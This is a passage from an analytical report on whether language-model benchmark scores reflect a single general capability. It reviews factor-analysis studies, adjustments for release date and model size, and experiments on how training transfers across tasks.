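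Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor is "illusory" and merely a proxy for size. He bases this on a comparison of two five-factor models. In a conventional model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. In his own model, which includes parameter count, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But his model also replaced the straight-line relation between factors and scores with an S-shaped one. With only that change and no size term, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. Changing the curve is therefore enough to split the dominant factor. Parameter count also explained only 47% of the variance in the dominant factor.

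Kearns's test on held-out subtasks also suggests that model size does not fully explain why scores are correlated, because scores on the other subtasks predicted the missing one far better than size did. He left out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted a prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask and tested it on the highest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using parameter count alone, 1.47 using principal components, which Ruan and colleagues had used for their forecasts, and 1.16 using Kearns's factors.

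The advantage of his factors over the principal components is much less certain. His factors did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from a single subtask about the order of events.

Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale. Developers generally train newer models on more and better data than older models of the same size, so removing the effect of parameter count leaves much of the resulting improvement in the scores.

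### Removing release date

Krakauer removed the release-date trend from 19 models' scores on the same five benchmarks. Date explained between 47% of the variance in scores (on the school arithmetic test GSM8K) and 72% (on the science test GPQA Diamond). After the adjustment, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive and averaged 0.71. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and parallel analysis still retained only one component. Krakauer compares the 0.71 with an average of 0.82 before adjustment, but that figure appears to come from his larger set of eight benchmarks. For these five, the average before adjustment was about 0.88 by the earlier estimate, so the adjustment probably lowered the correlations somewhat more than his comparison suggests.

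The adjusted correlations also divide the tests into two groups. GSM8K and the short programming problems of HumanEval correlate at 0.90, and MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at only 0.47. This is better evidence for two groups of skills than the correlations that remained after Krakauer removed the first component, because subtracting a date trend, unlike removing a component, does not by itself produce negative correlations. Still, with 19 models, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.9.

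Another way to limit the influence of release date is to compare only models from the same period. Krakauer did this with the benchmarks GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MMLU.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

When Krakauer analysed 22 models from all periods together, the first component accounted for 93% of the variance, more than in any single period. Pooling the periods hides the decline in this share over time. He links the decline to the arrival of reasoning models and takes it as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. The models in the first period were released within about a year of one another, so a long-term trend cannot explain all of that period's high correlations.

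The last row is very weak evidence about whether the general factor has weakened. With four models and four unrelated tests, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average by chance alone, and here it explains 64%. Krakauer himself says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

Correlations can also fall because the models in a sample are more alike. Suppose the general part of each score has a variance of 0.73 and the part specific to each test has a variance of 0.27, so any two tests correlate at 0.73. If a later sample contains only strong models and the standard deviation of the general part is half as large, its variance falls to 0.18. The correlation then falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.27) = 0.40, although the tests depend on the general part as much as before. It falls further on benchmarks that the best models have nearly saturated, because most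 of the remaining variation is noise.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is a larger and more recent analysis. It uses scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs all the tests itself with the same software, which removes some of the differences in method found when developers report their own results. The main sample has 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model with one setting for how much it reasons, so a model can appear more than once. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

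Zhu fixed the hypotheses and their thresholds in advance, in a plan written about an hour before the data, according to file timestamps. One hypothesis was that adjusting for date would lower the first factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, and Zhu reported the hypothesis as not met. This narrow miss matters less than the uncertainty in the estimate. Zhu bootstrapped the result by repeatedly resampling the 96 configurations at random, and obtained a 95% interval from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. The data are therefore compatible with either a large effect of date on the share or no effect.

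Zhu based the 15-point threshold on a reading of Kearns in which correcting for model size lowered the dominant factor from 72% to 41%. Zhu later recognised that this reading was mistaken but did not change the threshold.

These percentages are not comparable with Krakauer's. Krakauer measured the first component's share of all the variance. Zhu extracted three factors and divided the first factor's sum of squared loadings, 7.79, by the total for all three, 10.45. If Zhu had extracted only one factor, this calculation would have given 100% by definition.

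The size of the drop varied in Zhu's other checks. With only one configuration per model, 89 in all, the first factor's share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%. Among 58 configurations with known training compute, removing date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, but removing date and compute together lowered it by only 9.3. Removing more can lower the share less because the share is a ratio, which rises when an adjustment takes proportionally more from the smaller factors than from the first.

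The number of factors was more stable than the share of variance explained. Using parallel analysis, Zhu found one factor both before and after adjusting for release date. A separate result shows that the scores share more than a trend over time. Release timing and the available information on scale predicted 46% of the variance in held-out scores on four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, while the average of a configuration's other eleven scores predicted 77%.

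### A second dimension that a structural test can miss

Zhu's data include four benchmarks of work, which Zhu calls economic: GDPval, a test of command-line tasks, a test of banking workflows and a test in which the model uses tools to help a simulated customer. If such work required an ability that academic tests do not, these four might form a separate factor. They did not under the rule Zhu had set in advance, because only one factor passed parallel analysis after adjusting for release date.

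When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with values from 0.50 to 1.01. A loading can exceed 1 here because Zhu allowed the factors to correlate, so the loadings are no longer plain correlations. A set of hard command-line tasks (0.82) and a test of broad knowledge that penalises invented answers (0.69) also loaded heavily on that factor, so it is not specific to paid work. Zhu had classified the command-line tasks as scientific coding, although the original plan grouped them with the economic benchmarks.

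Zhu then checked whether several factors would predict scores better than a single average. The procedure has four steps.

1. Leave out one benchmark and divide the 96 configurations into five groups.
2. Use four of the groups to estimate three factors from the remaining eleven benchmarks.
3. Use the same four groups to learn how the factors relate to the missing benchmark.
4. Predict the missing scores of the fifth group, then repeat until each group has served as the fifth.

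For comparison, Zhu also predicted the economic benchmarks from the average of the eleven benchmarks. With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages extreme weights, the three factors predicted 80.8% of the variance in the economic benchmarks and the average predicted 77.1%. The mean squared error was 0.037 lower with the three factors than with the average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. Two, four and five factors also predicted better than the average.

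The improvement also appeared on the eight non-economic benchmarks, where it averaged 0.048. Zhu's battery therefore seems to contain more than one dimension, but the additional dimensions do not separate work tests from academic ones. These predictions used scores that were not adjusted for release date, so they do not show that the additional dimensions would remain among models of the same age.

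Two methods based on decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting, gave the opposite result. Decision trees predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups, such as those above and below a certain score. Using the three factors instead of the average raised the error by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. Both methods had already predicted less accurately than ridge regression from the average alone, and 96 configurations give them little data to learn how three inputs combine. These are reasons to favour the linear result, but Zhu's plan had not specified which method would count, so that result is less secure than its narrow interval suggests.

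Parallel analysis finds no second factor, yet several factors predict better than one. A small hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Six tests measure agentic work and six measure academic knowledge. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.80, and tests of different kinds correlate at 0.70. The example has two dimensions by construction, because the agentic tests share something that the academic tests lack.

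The first eigenvalue is 1 + 5 × 0.80 + 6 × 0.70 = 9.2, and the second is 1 + 5 × 0.80 − 6 × 0.70 = 0.8. In random data with as many models and benchmarks as Zhu's, the second eigenvalue stayed below 1.57 in 95% of cases. An analyst who used that threshold would keep only one factor. With more models the threshold would fall towards 1 but never reach 0.8, so the analyst would miss the second dimension however large the sample.

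The second factor is easy to detect by testing predictions. The average of the other eleven tests predicts 72.3% of the variance in an agentic test. Using separately weighted averages for the agentic and academic tests raises this to 76.6%. The squared error falls by 0.043, close to the 0.037 reduction that Zhu found. The second eigenvalue in Zhu's data was 0.91, which is also too small to count as a factor under the rule, but including the second factor still improved predictions.

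Parallel analysis is therefore good evidence that a general factor exists, but weak evidence that it is the only factor. Zhu recommends that makers of new benchmarks report both kinds of test. A benchmark that passes both might still fail to predict performance outside the leaderboard, since both use only benchmark scores.

### Why the number of factors varies

Other researchers have found three or eight factors where Zhu found one. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which identifies the point beyond which more factors improve the fit too little to justify the added complexity. It suggested three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), reasoning (17%) and language modelling, or predicting the next piece of text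 (31%).

With so few models, the fit was poor. One common measure of fit was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second analysis used a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and also found three factors. Training models to follow instructions seemed to affect the factors differently, since models with this training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). A single ability could not produce that contrast, but the language modelling tests measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, and developers deliberately move a model away from that task when they train it to follow instructions.

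Burnell and colleagues did not remove size from their scores, but they published enough correlations to do so for the factors.

| Pair of factors | Correlation | After removing size |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Language modelling and reasoning | 0.22 | −0.04 |

The right-hand column comes from the partial correlation formula. Comprehension and reasoning correlate at 0.51, and size correlates at 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning. The numerator is therefore 0.51 − 0.70 × 0.51 = 0.153, and dividing by 0.614 gives 0.25. On these figures, size explains most of what the three factors have in common. This is the least favourable result for a general capability among the studies here, but 29 models are too few to settle the question, since the 95% interval around 0.25 runs from about −0.1 to 0.6.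 The models also date from 2020 to early 2023, so they predate most of the systems in the current dispute.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors. They used the old rule of keeping factors with an eigenvalue above 1, and also required the factors to explain 85% of the variance. The eight include long-document comprehension, instruction following, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. The factors often did not match the obvious subject groupings. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests but ended up on different factors. Maimon and colleagues describe eight as a balance between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and do not claim it is the only correct number.

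| Study | Models or configurations | Tests | Rule for choosing the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | parallel analysis | 1 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | parallel analysis | 5, or 6 after removing size |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | eigenvalue above 1, and 85% of variance | 8 |

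These studies differ in their tests and models as well as in their rules for choosing the number of factors. Five benchmarks cannot reveal eight abilities, and a study of thousands of models can detect small factors that a study of 19 would miss. Zhu's data isolate the effect of the rule because the models and tests stayed the same. On the same 96 configurations, parallel analysis supported one factor, while the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises each additional parameter, favoured four.

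How an analyst presents the factors can matter as much as their number. In the example with twelve tests, two different solutions reproduce every correlation in the table exactly. The first has a general factor with a loading of 0.87 on every test, and a second factor with a loading of 0.22 on the agentic tests and −0.22 on the academic ones. The general factor accounts for 94% of the shared variance. The other solution has an "agentic" factor with loadings of 0.77 on the agentic tests and 0.45 on the academic ones, and an "academic" factor with those two values reversed. Each of these factors accounts for half of the shared variance.

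Analysts call the move from one solution to the other a rotation, and often do it because the resulting factors are easier to name. Maimon and colleagues assume that their factors are uncorrelated, so the variance that a general factor would explain has to be divided among the eight. Their list of named skills is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, just as a large first factor is compatible with several more specific abilities.

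### Whether date is a confound or a measure of progress

The case for removing release date is that a shared rise in scores from year to year does not show how the skills are connected. Zhu points out that a leaderboard of models released months apart ranks them largely on a dimension that correlates with release date. Someone choosing among today's models gains little from knowing that they all beat the models of 2023, so a comparison within a single release period is more useful to them.

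The argument against removing release date and size is that both may be related to real capability. Newer models have better data, better algorithms and more training. If those things raise a general capability, release date is one of the best available indicators of it, and removing date would remove much of what the analyst wants to measure. Zhu accepts this, and says that the part of the scores that follows date contains real progress. Similarly, a larger network may be more capable because it is larger, so we would expect a real general ability to correlate with parameter count, as Kearns found the general factor does. Adult height also depends heavily on genes without being only a proxy for them.

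A table of scores cannot settle the argument, because the trend would be the same whichever side is right. Zhu notes that separating real improvement from other effects of time would require evaluating an older and a newer model under the same conditions at the same time, which a leaderboard cannot provide. Even that comparison would show only how much models had improved, not whether improvement in one subject had caused improvement in another.

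This limits what date adjustment can contribute to the dispute over narrow skills. Sutskever's charge is about what recent training has added to the models, but an analyst who subtracts the trend removes most of that gain before looking at the correlations. The differences that remain are between models of the same age, and they could have a different explanation from the gains over time. A general capability from pre-training might distinguish strong models from weak ones in any given month, for instance, while separate work on each subject produced most of the rise from one year to the next, or the reverse could be true.

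A correlation that remains after these adjustments does not prove a general capability. In the earlier example of shared effort on separate skills, some companies would still put in more overall effort than others at any one time, so scores would still correlate after adjusting for date. Adjusting for compute as well would only partly remove this correlation, because compute does not measure the quality of the data or the skill of the staff. To hold all of these constant, a researcher would need models from the same company, of the same size and age, that differ only in the tasks they were trained on.

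## Whether training on one kind of task raises scores on others

Unlike a leaderboard, an experiment can compare two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on task A. A researcher tests the original model on A and on a different task B, trains a copy on A, and then tests the copy on both. If the trained copy does better on B by more than chance would explain, the training on A caused the improvement.

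### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the average gain on untrained tasks divided by the gain on the trained task. If training on task A raises the score on A from 40% to 60% and the score on task B from 30% to 36%, the ratio is 6/20, or 0.3.

The earlier examples imply a ratio of 1 for a single general capability, 0.73 for Thomson's overlapping elements, 0.3 for mutual support among ten abilities and 0 for separate skills. If benchmarks share blind spots, the ratio depends on which test is B. It could be high for another benchmark with the same format and low for work without that format, so a high ratio between two exam-style tests could reflect either a general capability or skill with exams.

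Percentage points can distort the ratio. For example, a model with a capability of 140 on Epoch AI's scale would score 50% on a test with a difficulty of 140 and 12% on one with a difficulty of 160, if both tests have a slope of 0.1. If training on the easier test raised the model's capability by 10, its scores would rise to 73% and 27%. The gains are 23 and 15 points, a ratio of 0.65, even though both come from the same increase in capability. In logits, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, both scores rise by 1, so the ratio is 1. Most papers report percentage points, so the ratios below use them unless stated otherwise. A ratio also means little when the gain on the trained task is close to zero.

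### Training on software repair

Several groups have trained open-weight models on SWE-bench trajectories, which are step-by-step records of attempts to fix a bug. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these models with the versions that existed before this training. They chose tests on which transfer should have been easy. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so they made three tests from Django's code, in which the model has to write a function from its description, finish a half-written function, or find and correct a broken one. A fourth test, LiveCodeBench, consists of self-contained programming problems.

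The seven models had gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench. In the 28 comparisons on other tests, scores fell 18 times and rose ten times. Each model's average change across its four comparisons, divided by its SWE-bench gain, ranges from −2.25 to 0.06, with a median of about −0.1. The model at −2.25 often failed to follow the instructions at all. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Each model attempted each of 359 Django problems only once, so a score near 60% has a margin of error of about five points.

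Shibaev and colleagues also trained six models, each on one of the three Django tasks. All six improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they were trained on, but 13 of their 18 scores on other tasks fell. One small model's score on repairing functions rose from 17.8% to 41.0%, while its other scores each changed by less than three points.

A model answers each Django test in a single reply, but on SWE-bench it searches through files and makes changes over many steps. One of the original models scored only 7% on SWE-bench. Its four descendants scored between 34% and 40%, and some of that gain probably came from learning to work over many steps, which doesn't help in a single reply. This fits the description of an eval-shaped skill fairly well, except that it may also be useful on real projects, where programmers use step-by-step coding agents.

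### Imitation and reinforcement learning in mathematics

How far gains transfer depends on the training method as well as the task. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) rewards it for good answers it produces itself. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics did not carry those gains over to other fields. Gains transferred more in models trained with RL than in models trained with supervised fine-tuning, regardless of model size or family.

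Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger model, while another was rewarded only for correct final answers. The averages in the table were recalculated from the individual test scores because some of the averages printed in the paper do not match those scores.

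| Tests | Gain from imitation | Ratio | Gain from RL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 22.1 | | 26.2 | |
| Science, coding and medical questions (3) | 0.9 | 0.04 | 9.5 | 0.36 |
| Planning (1) | 57.9 | 2.62 | 54.7 | 2.09 |
| Conversation, instructions and other tests that need little reasoning (4) | −24.5 | −1.11 | 7.6 | 0.29 |

The planning result is suspicious. A third copy, trained to imitate answers without long reasoning, also gained 59 points in planning but less than five in mathematics, so skill in mathematics can hardly be the cause. The original model scored only 10.7% on the planning test, perhaps because it seldom answered in a form that the grader accepted. Huan and colleagues' own measure, the Transferability Index, is a transfer ratio based on percentage gains, with the gain in mathematics as the denominator. Because that gain is so small, the third copy's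 index is 742% on the non-mathematical reasoning tests.

Without the planning test, RL on mathematics has a ratio of about a third. This is far from the ratio that the strict version of a general capability implies, but well above zero, and scores also rose on tests that bear little resemblance to mathematics. The copy trained by imitation lost much of its ability to hold a conversation or follow instructions.

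The abstract of the version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives on-policy training as a more specific cause than RL. In on-policy training, the model learns from its own outputs, whether the signal comes from a reward or from supervision. On this account, imitating another model's text moves the network further from its earlier state. The measurements support this for mathematics, where the internal representations of the RL copy moved less than half as far as those of the other copy (8.5 against 19.2). On tests that need little reasoning, the two copies moved almost equally far (36.9 against 38.2), although their scores differed most there.

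In this comparison, imitation did more damage than RL, although Sutskever suspected that RL makes models too single-minded. Shibaev and colleagues' results weakly support this finding, since DeepSWE-Preview, which its developers trained with RL, was the only one of their seven models with more gains than losses.

### One environment at a time

RL does not guarantee transfer either. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of five simulated environments and tested them in all five. In WebShop the model buys products online, in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine, in TextCraft it makes Minecraft items, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves through a grid. The table gives the scores of a model with 7 billion parameters.

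| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 points in the others, a ratio of 0.08. The ratio was 0.07 for a model with 3 billion parameters.

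The effects behind these averages varied widely. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, more than the 14.9 points it added on SearchQA itself. Both environments reward good search queries, and after training the model no longer pasted the whole instruction into the search bar. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score by 18.3 points. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on the list. Skills carried over easily within one environment, where training on easy shopping tasks alone raised scores on hard ones by 60 points. The model had therefore learned skills that applied beyond the tasks it trained on, but much of what it learned was specific to one environment.

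A more elaborate environment gave better results. Surge AI, which builds RL environments, made one called Corecraft that simulates customer support at an online computer parts shop. It contains more than 2,500 customers, orders, products and other records. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), all at Surge AI, trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 Corecraft tasks. The model's pass rate on 150 other Corecraft tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The researchers then ran four outside tests.

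| Outside test | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel (several function calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% | 0.40 |
| BFCL Simple (single function calls) | 91.5% | 93.5% | 0.18 |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% | 0.65 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% | 0.60 |

The average ratio is 0.45, or 0.84 in logits, which adjust for the two BFCL scores being near their ceiling. Toolathlon is the most informative of the four because it includes tasks, such as managing servers and marking coursework, that have little to do with selling computer parts. The model also became more reliable on Toolathlon, solving 17.6% of tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3%.

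Surge AI has a commercial interest in this result. Mehta and colleagues also presented *Corecraft* (2026) at a workshop of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and the abstract there gives the gains of 4.5 and 7.4 points. They credit the realism and quality of the environment, but they trained only one model and did not compare the environment with a simplified version, so the same number of plainer tasks might have produced similar gains. All four outside tests also involve calling software tools, so the experiment shows transfer from one kind of tool use to others, but not whether mathematics or writing improved.

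### New questions from the same benchmark

Developers often check for narrow learning by keeping some of a benchmark's questions out of the training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found that this check is too easy to pass. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by RL on a benchmark's training questions, and trained other copies directly on its test questions. They then compared the two on the test questions:

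gap = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test set

Across four benchmarks of mathematics and medical questions, models trained on the test set never scored much more than 1% higher than models trained on the training set. On HeadQA, the medical benchmark, the larger model's score rose from 52.2% to 75.2% after training on the training set and to 75.6% after training on the test set. Training on a tenth of the MATH training questions gave nearly the same score as training on all of them (73.6% and 74.0%). With imitation, the gap between training on the test set and training on the training set ranged from 5% to 36%.

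Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks no longer distinguish real generalisation from pattern matching. A more charitable interpretation is that RL taught habits that help throughout the benchmark, rather than specific answers. On either interpretation, doing well on unseen questions from the same source is weak evidence of transfer to anything else.

In a harder test, the models were trained on 2,000 closely related problems and then tested on problems that were less and less similar in meaning. The larger model's gain fell from 7.3 points on the most similar problems to 6.5, 5.0, 1.3 and finally −2.5. The smaller model's gain fell from 2.3 to −3.8. Each group had only 80 problems, so a change of −2.5 points is a difference of two problems and does not show that training did harm. The steady decline in both models is stronger evidence that training helps less as problems become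 less similar.

Chen and colleagues also changed a rule in some problems, such as the order of arithmetic operations. The larger model's score dropped from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on these, and it often applied the usual rule anyway. They tested the RL-trained models but not the same models before RL, so we can't tell whether RL caused this weakness.

### Many environments at once

The experiments above used one task or a handful, while companies now buy training environments in bulk. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 small environments for tasks such as sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. Each environment generates unlimited new problems and makes them harder as the model improves. They trained four models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Each increase in the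 number of training environments raised scores on the unseen ones. Since a single environment could supply endless problems, the improvement came from the variety of environments rather than the number of problems.

They then trained in all 400 environments, starting from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 hours of processor time on a large RL data set. Its average on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.4 points after about 1,100 more hours. Continuing the original training for 3,600 more hours added 0.5 points. The gain is modest, and the outside benchmarks, like the environments, consist of short problems with checkable answers, but none of the environments was built to imitate the benchmarks.

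Variety also helped in other studies of small models. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved more on mathematics after training on 20,000 artificial problems from four coding environments than after training on 25,000 real contest problems. In *EnvFactory* (2026), three models did better on an outside test of tool use as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 to 85. The second increase helped less than the first, probably because the later environments overlapped with earlier ones.

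*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that studies adding tasks and environments often keep the same harness, the software through which a model acts and receives results. A model could then learn to use that harness well, which would raise its scores in every environment that shares it.

### From small models to frontier training

Most of the models trained in these studies had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the ratios, from below zero to about 0.45, are not estimates for the leading models. Larger models may transfer better. *EnvScaler* (2026) attributes small models' weaker generalisation after RL to their weaker basic abilities. Corecraft used by far the largest model and found one of the higher ratios, but its task and tests also differed from those in the other studies, and Xi and colleagues found almost no difference between models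 with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Part of the gain on a trained task may also come from getting used to an unfamiliar interface, which lowers the ratio of gains on other tasks to gains on the trained task. A leading model that already knows how to use a web shop has less to learn about the interface, so more of any further improvement might carry over to other tasks. The severe losses are also unlikely in leading models, because their developers train on broad mixtures of data and would notice if a model could no longer follow instructions.

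A large gain on one benchmark can leave performance on closely related tasks unchanged, and training in more environments tends to help in new ones. These two findings are safer to generalize because they do not depend on a particular ratio. Both concern what developers add after pre-training, so neither rules out a general capability that pre-training produced.

A frontier laboratory could answer much of this question by training two copies of a model, one with all its training environments and one without any for a particular field, such as spreadsheets. The difference between the copies' scores in that field would show how much the model's performance there depended on direct training.

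### Whether narrow training would show in the correlations

Step 1 of the reply to Sutskever is that narrow training would raise some scores and leave others behind. Xi and colleagues' table shows when this is true. If the five trained models had come from five companies that had each bought one environment, a leaderboard of their scores would give little reason to suspect a general capability. Nine of the ten correlations between the tests are negative, and the average is −0.21, close to the −0.25 that five specialists with no transfer at all would produce.

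Now suppose every company trains in all five environments but their budgets differ, so that one company gets 20% of each gain in the table, the next 40%, and so on up to 100%. WebShop scores run from 40 to 86.5 and ALFWorld scores from 40 to 92, and the companies rank in the same order on both. The correlation between scores in any two environments is 1, even if training in one environment doesn't raise scores in any other.

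One network can learn several skills that barely help each other. Xi and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of all five environments, and it did well in each. Training in one environment after another also caused little loss in performance. A model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than with TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3.

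Transfer could also produce the correlation without any shared priorities, as in the mutualism example, where ten abilities with a transfer ratio of 0.3 correlated at 0.73. More generally, if companies divide their effort among ten skills independently and the transfer ratio is t, two tests correlate at

r = (2t + 8t²) / (1 + 9t²)

The term 2t comes from training on either of the two skills, and 8t² comes from training on the other eight. Xi and colleagues' ratio of 0.08 gives a correlation of 0.20, while Huan and colleagues' 0.36 gives 0.81, which is higher than Epoch AI's median. Transfer alone could account for all of the observed correlation if it is as strong at the frontier as in the RL experiment on mathematics. If it is as weak as in Xi and colleagues' experiment, most of the correlation has to come from pre-training or from companies that train on the same things.

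Unequal preparation affects benchmark scores, and equal preparation can remove that effect. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared how models rank on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings agreed much better after every model had been trained for each test. In that experiment, training for the test made the scores look more like the product of one ability, which is the opposite of what step 1 predicts.

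Step 1 therefore fails for companies that all train on everything their customers and reviewers are likely to check. Tasks that no company had trained for would still show whether skills were trained separately, but well-known benchmarks probably include few such tasks.

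## Whether the index predicts unfamiliar tests and real work

A capability index should describe more than the benchmarks used to build it. Checking this requires results for several models, so that their order can be compared, on an outcome that was not used to build the index and that developers did not train for. An outcome already in the index would agree with it almost automatically, and training for the outcome can raise scores without any wider gain. Zhu's held-out test covered many models but stayed within one leaderboard. The other checks also fall short on at least one condition, some by much more than others.

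### The order of models and the level of their work

A result from outside the index can show whether models with higher index values do better than models with lower ones and, separately, how much of the work the models complete.

The ECI alone can predict the order of models' scores on a new test but not the scores themselves, because its formula also needs the test's difficulty, which nobody knows until some models have taken it. Suppose a new test has a slope of 0.1. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, and Claude Fable 5, with 162.5, would score 27% and 56% if the test's difficulty were 160, but 0.7% and 2.3% if it were 200. Claude Fable 5 scores higher in both cases, but in the second neither model is of much use.

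A model can score very differently on two tests of the same skill. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both measure whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, beat the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 42.4% on ExploitGym.

Even the index's ranking of models can be largely wrong for real work. In the earlier example, where the benchmarks shared a format, they correlated at 0.75 with one another, but an index of many of them correlated at only 0.46 with performance on real work.

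### Psychological tests for language models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models. It also introduced NeuroCognition, a set of three unfamiliar tests adapted from ones that psychologists use on people.

- In Raven's matrices, the model sees a grid of nine patterns with one missing and has to supply the missing one.
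- In a test of spatial working memory, it opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for opening boxes it could have ruled out.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it matches cards by colour, shape or number. It has to infer the rule from feedback, and the rule changes without warning after five correct answers in a row.

Ten models took the tests, in text and image versions. Their average scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the relation is clearly positive but its strength is uncertain. Psychologists have published these tests for decades, so the training data surely includes descriptions of them, but developers have little reason to train models for card sorting. This is fairly good evidence that the general factor extends beyond the usual benchmarks, although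 the new tests are still short puzzles that a program can grade.

The individual tests fit the pattern less well. The image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, among the six models with scores on both. Both estimates are very imprecise. The interval for the first is about −0.6 to 0.7 if it includes all ten models, and the interval for the second is 0.2 to 0.99. One plausible explanation for the difference is that most standard benchmarks use text and so provide little evidence of how well a model reasons from pictures.

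Models did worse with images than with text on all three tests. On the box test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the image came with a text description that added no information. Eleven people who took the box test did about equally well with either. Eight of the ten models struggled under different conditions than people did. A person who knows how well a model does on text benchmarks could therefore easily misjudge which other tasks it can do.

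The answer format mattered too. On the text version of Raven's matrices, Grok 4 Fast scored 69.0% and GPT-5 scored 54.0% when the models chose from eight options. When they had to write their own answers to the same questions, Grok 4 Fast was five percentage points behind GPT-5. A benchmark maker's choice of format would therefore have decided which model came out ahead.

### ARC-AGI-3 before and after its release

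The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be unfamiliar. The test consists of small interactive environments without instructions, and a model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation released the test in March 2026 and has published verified results since.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
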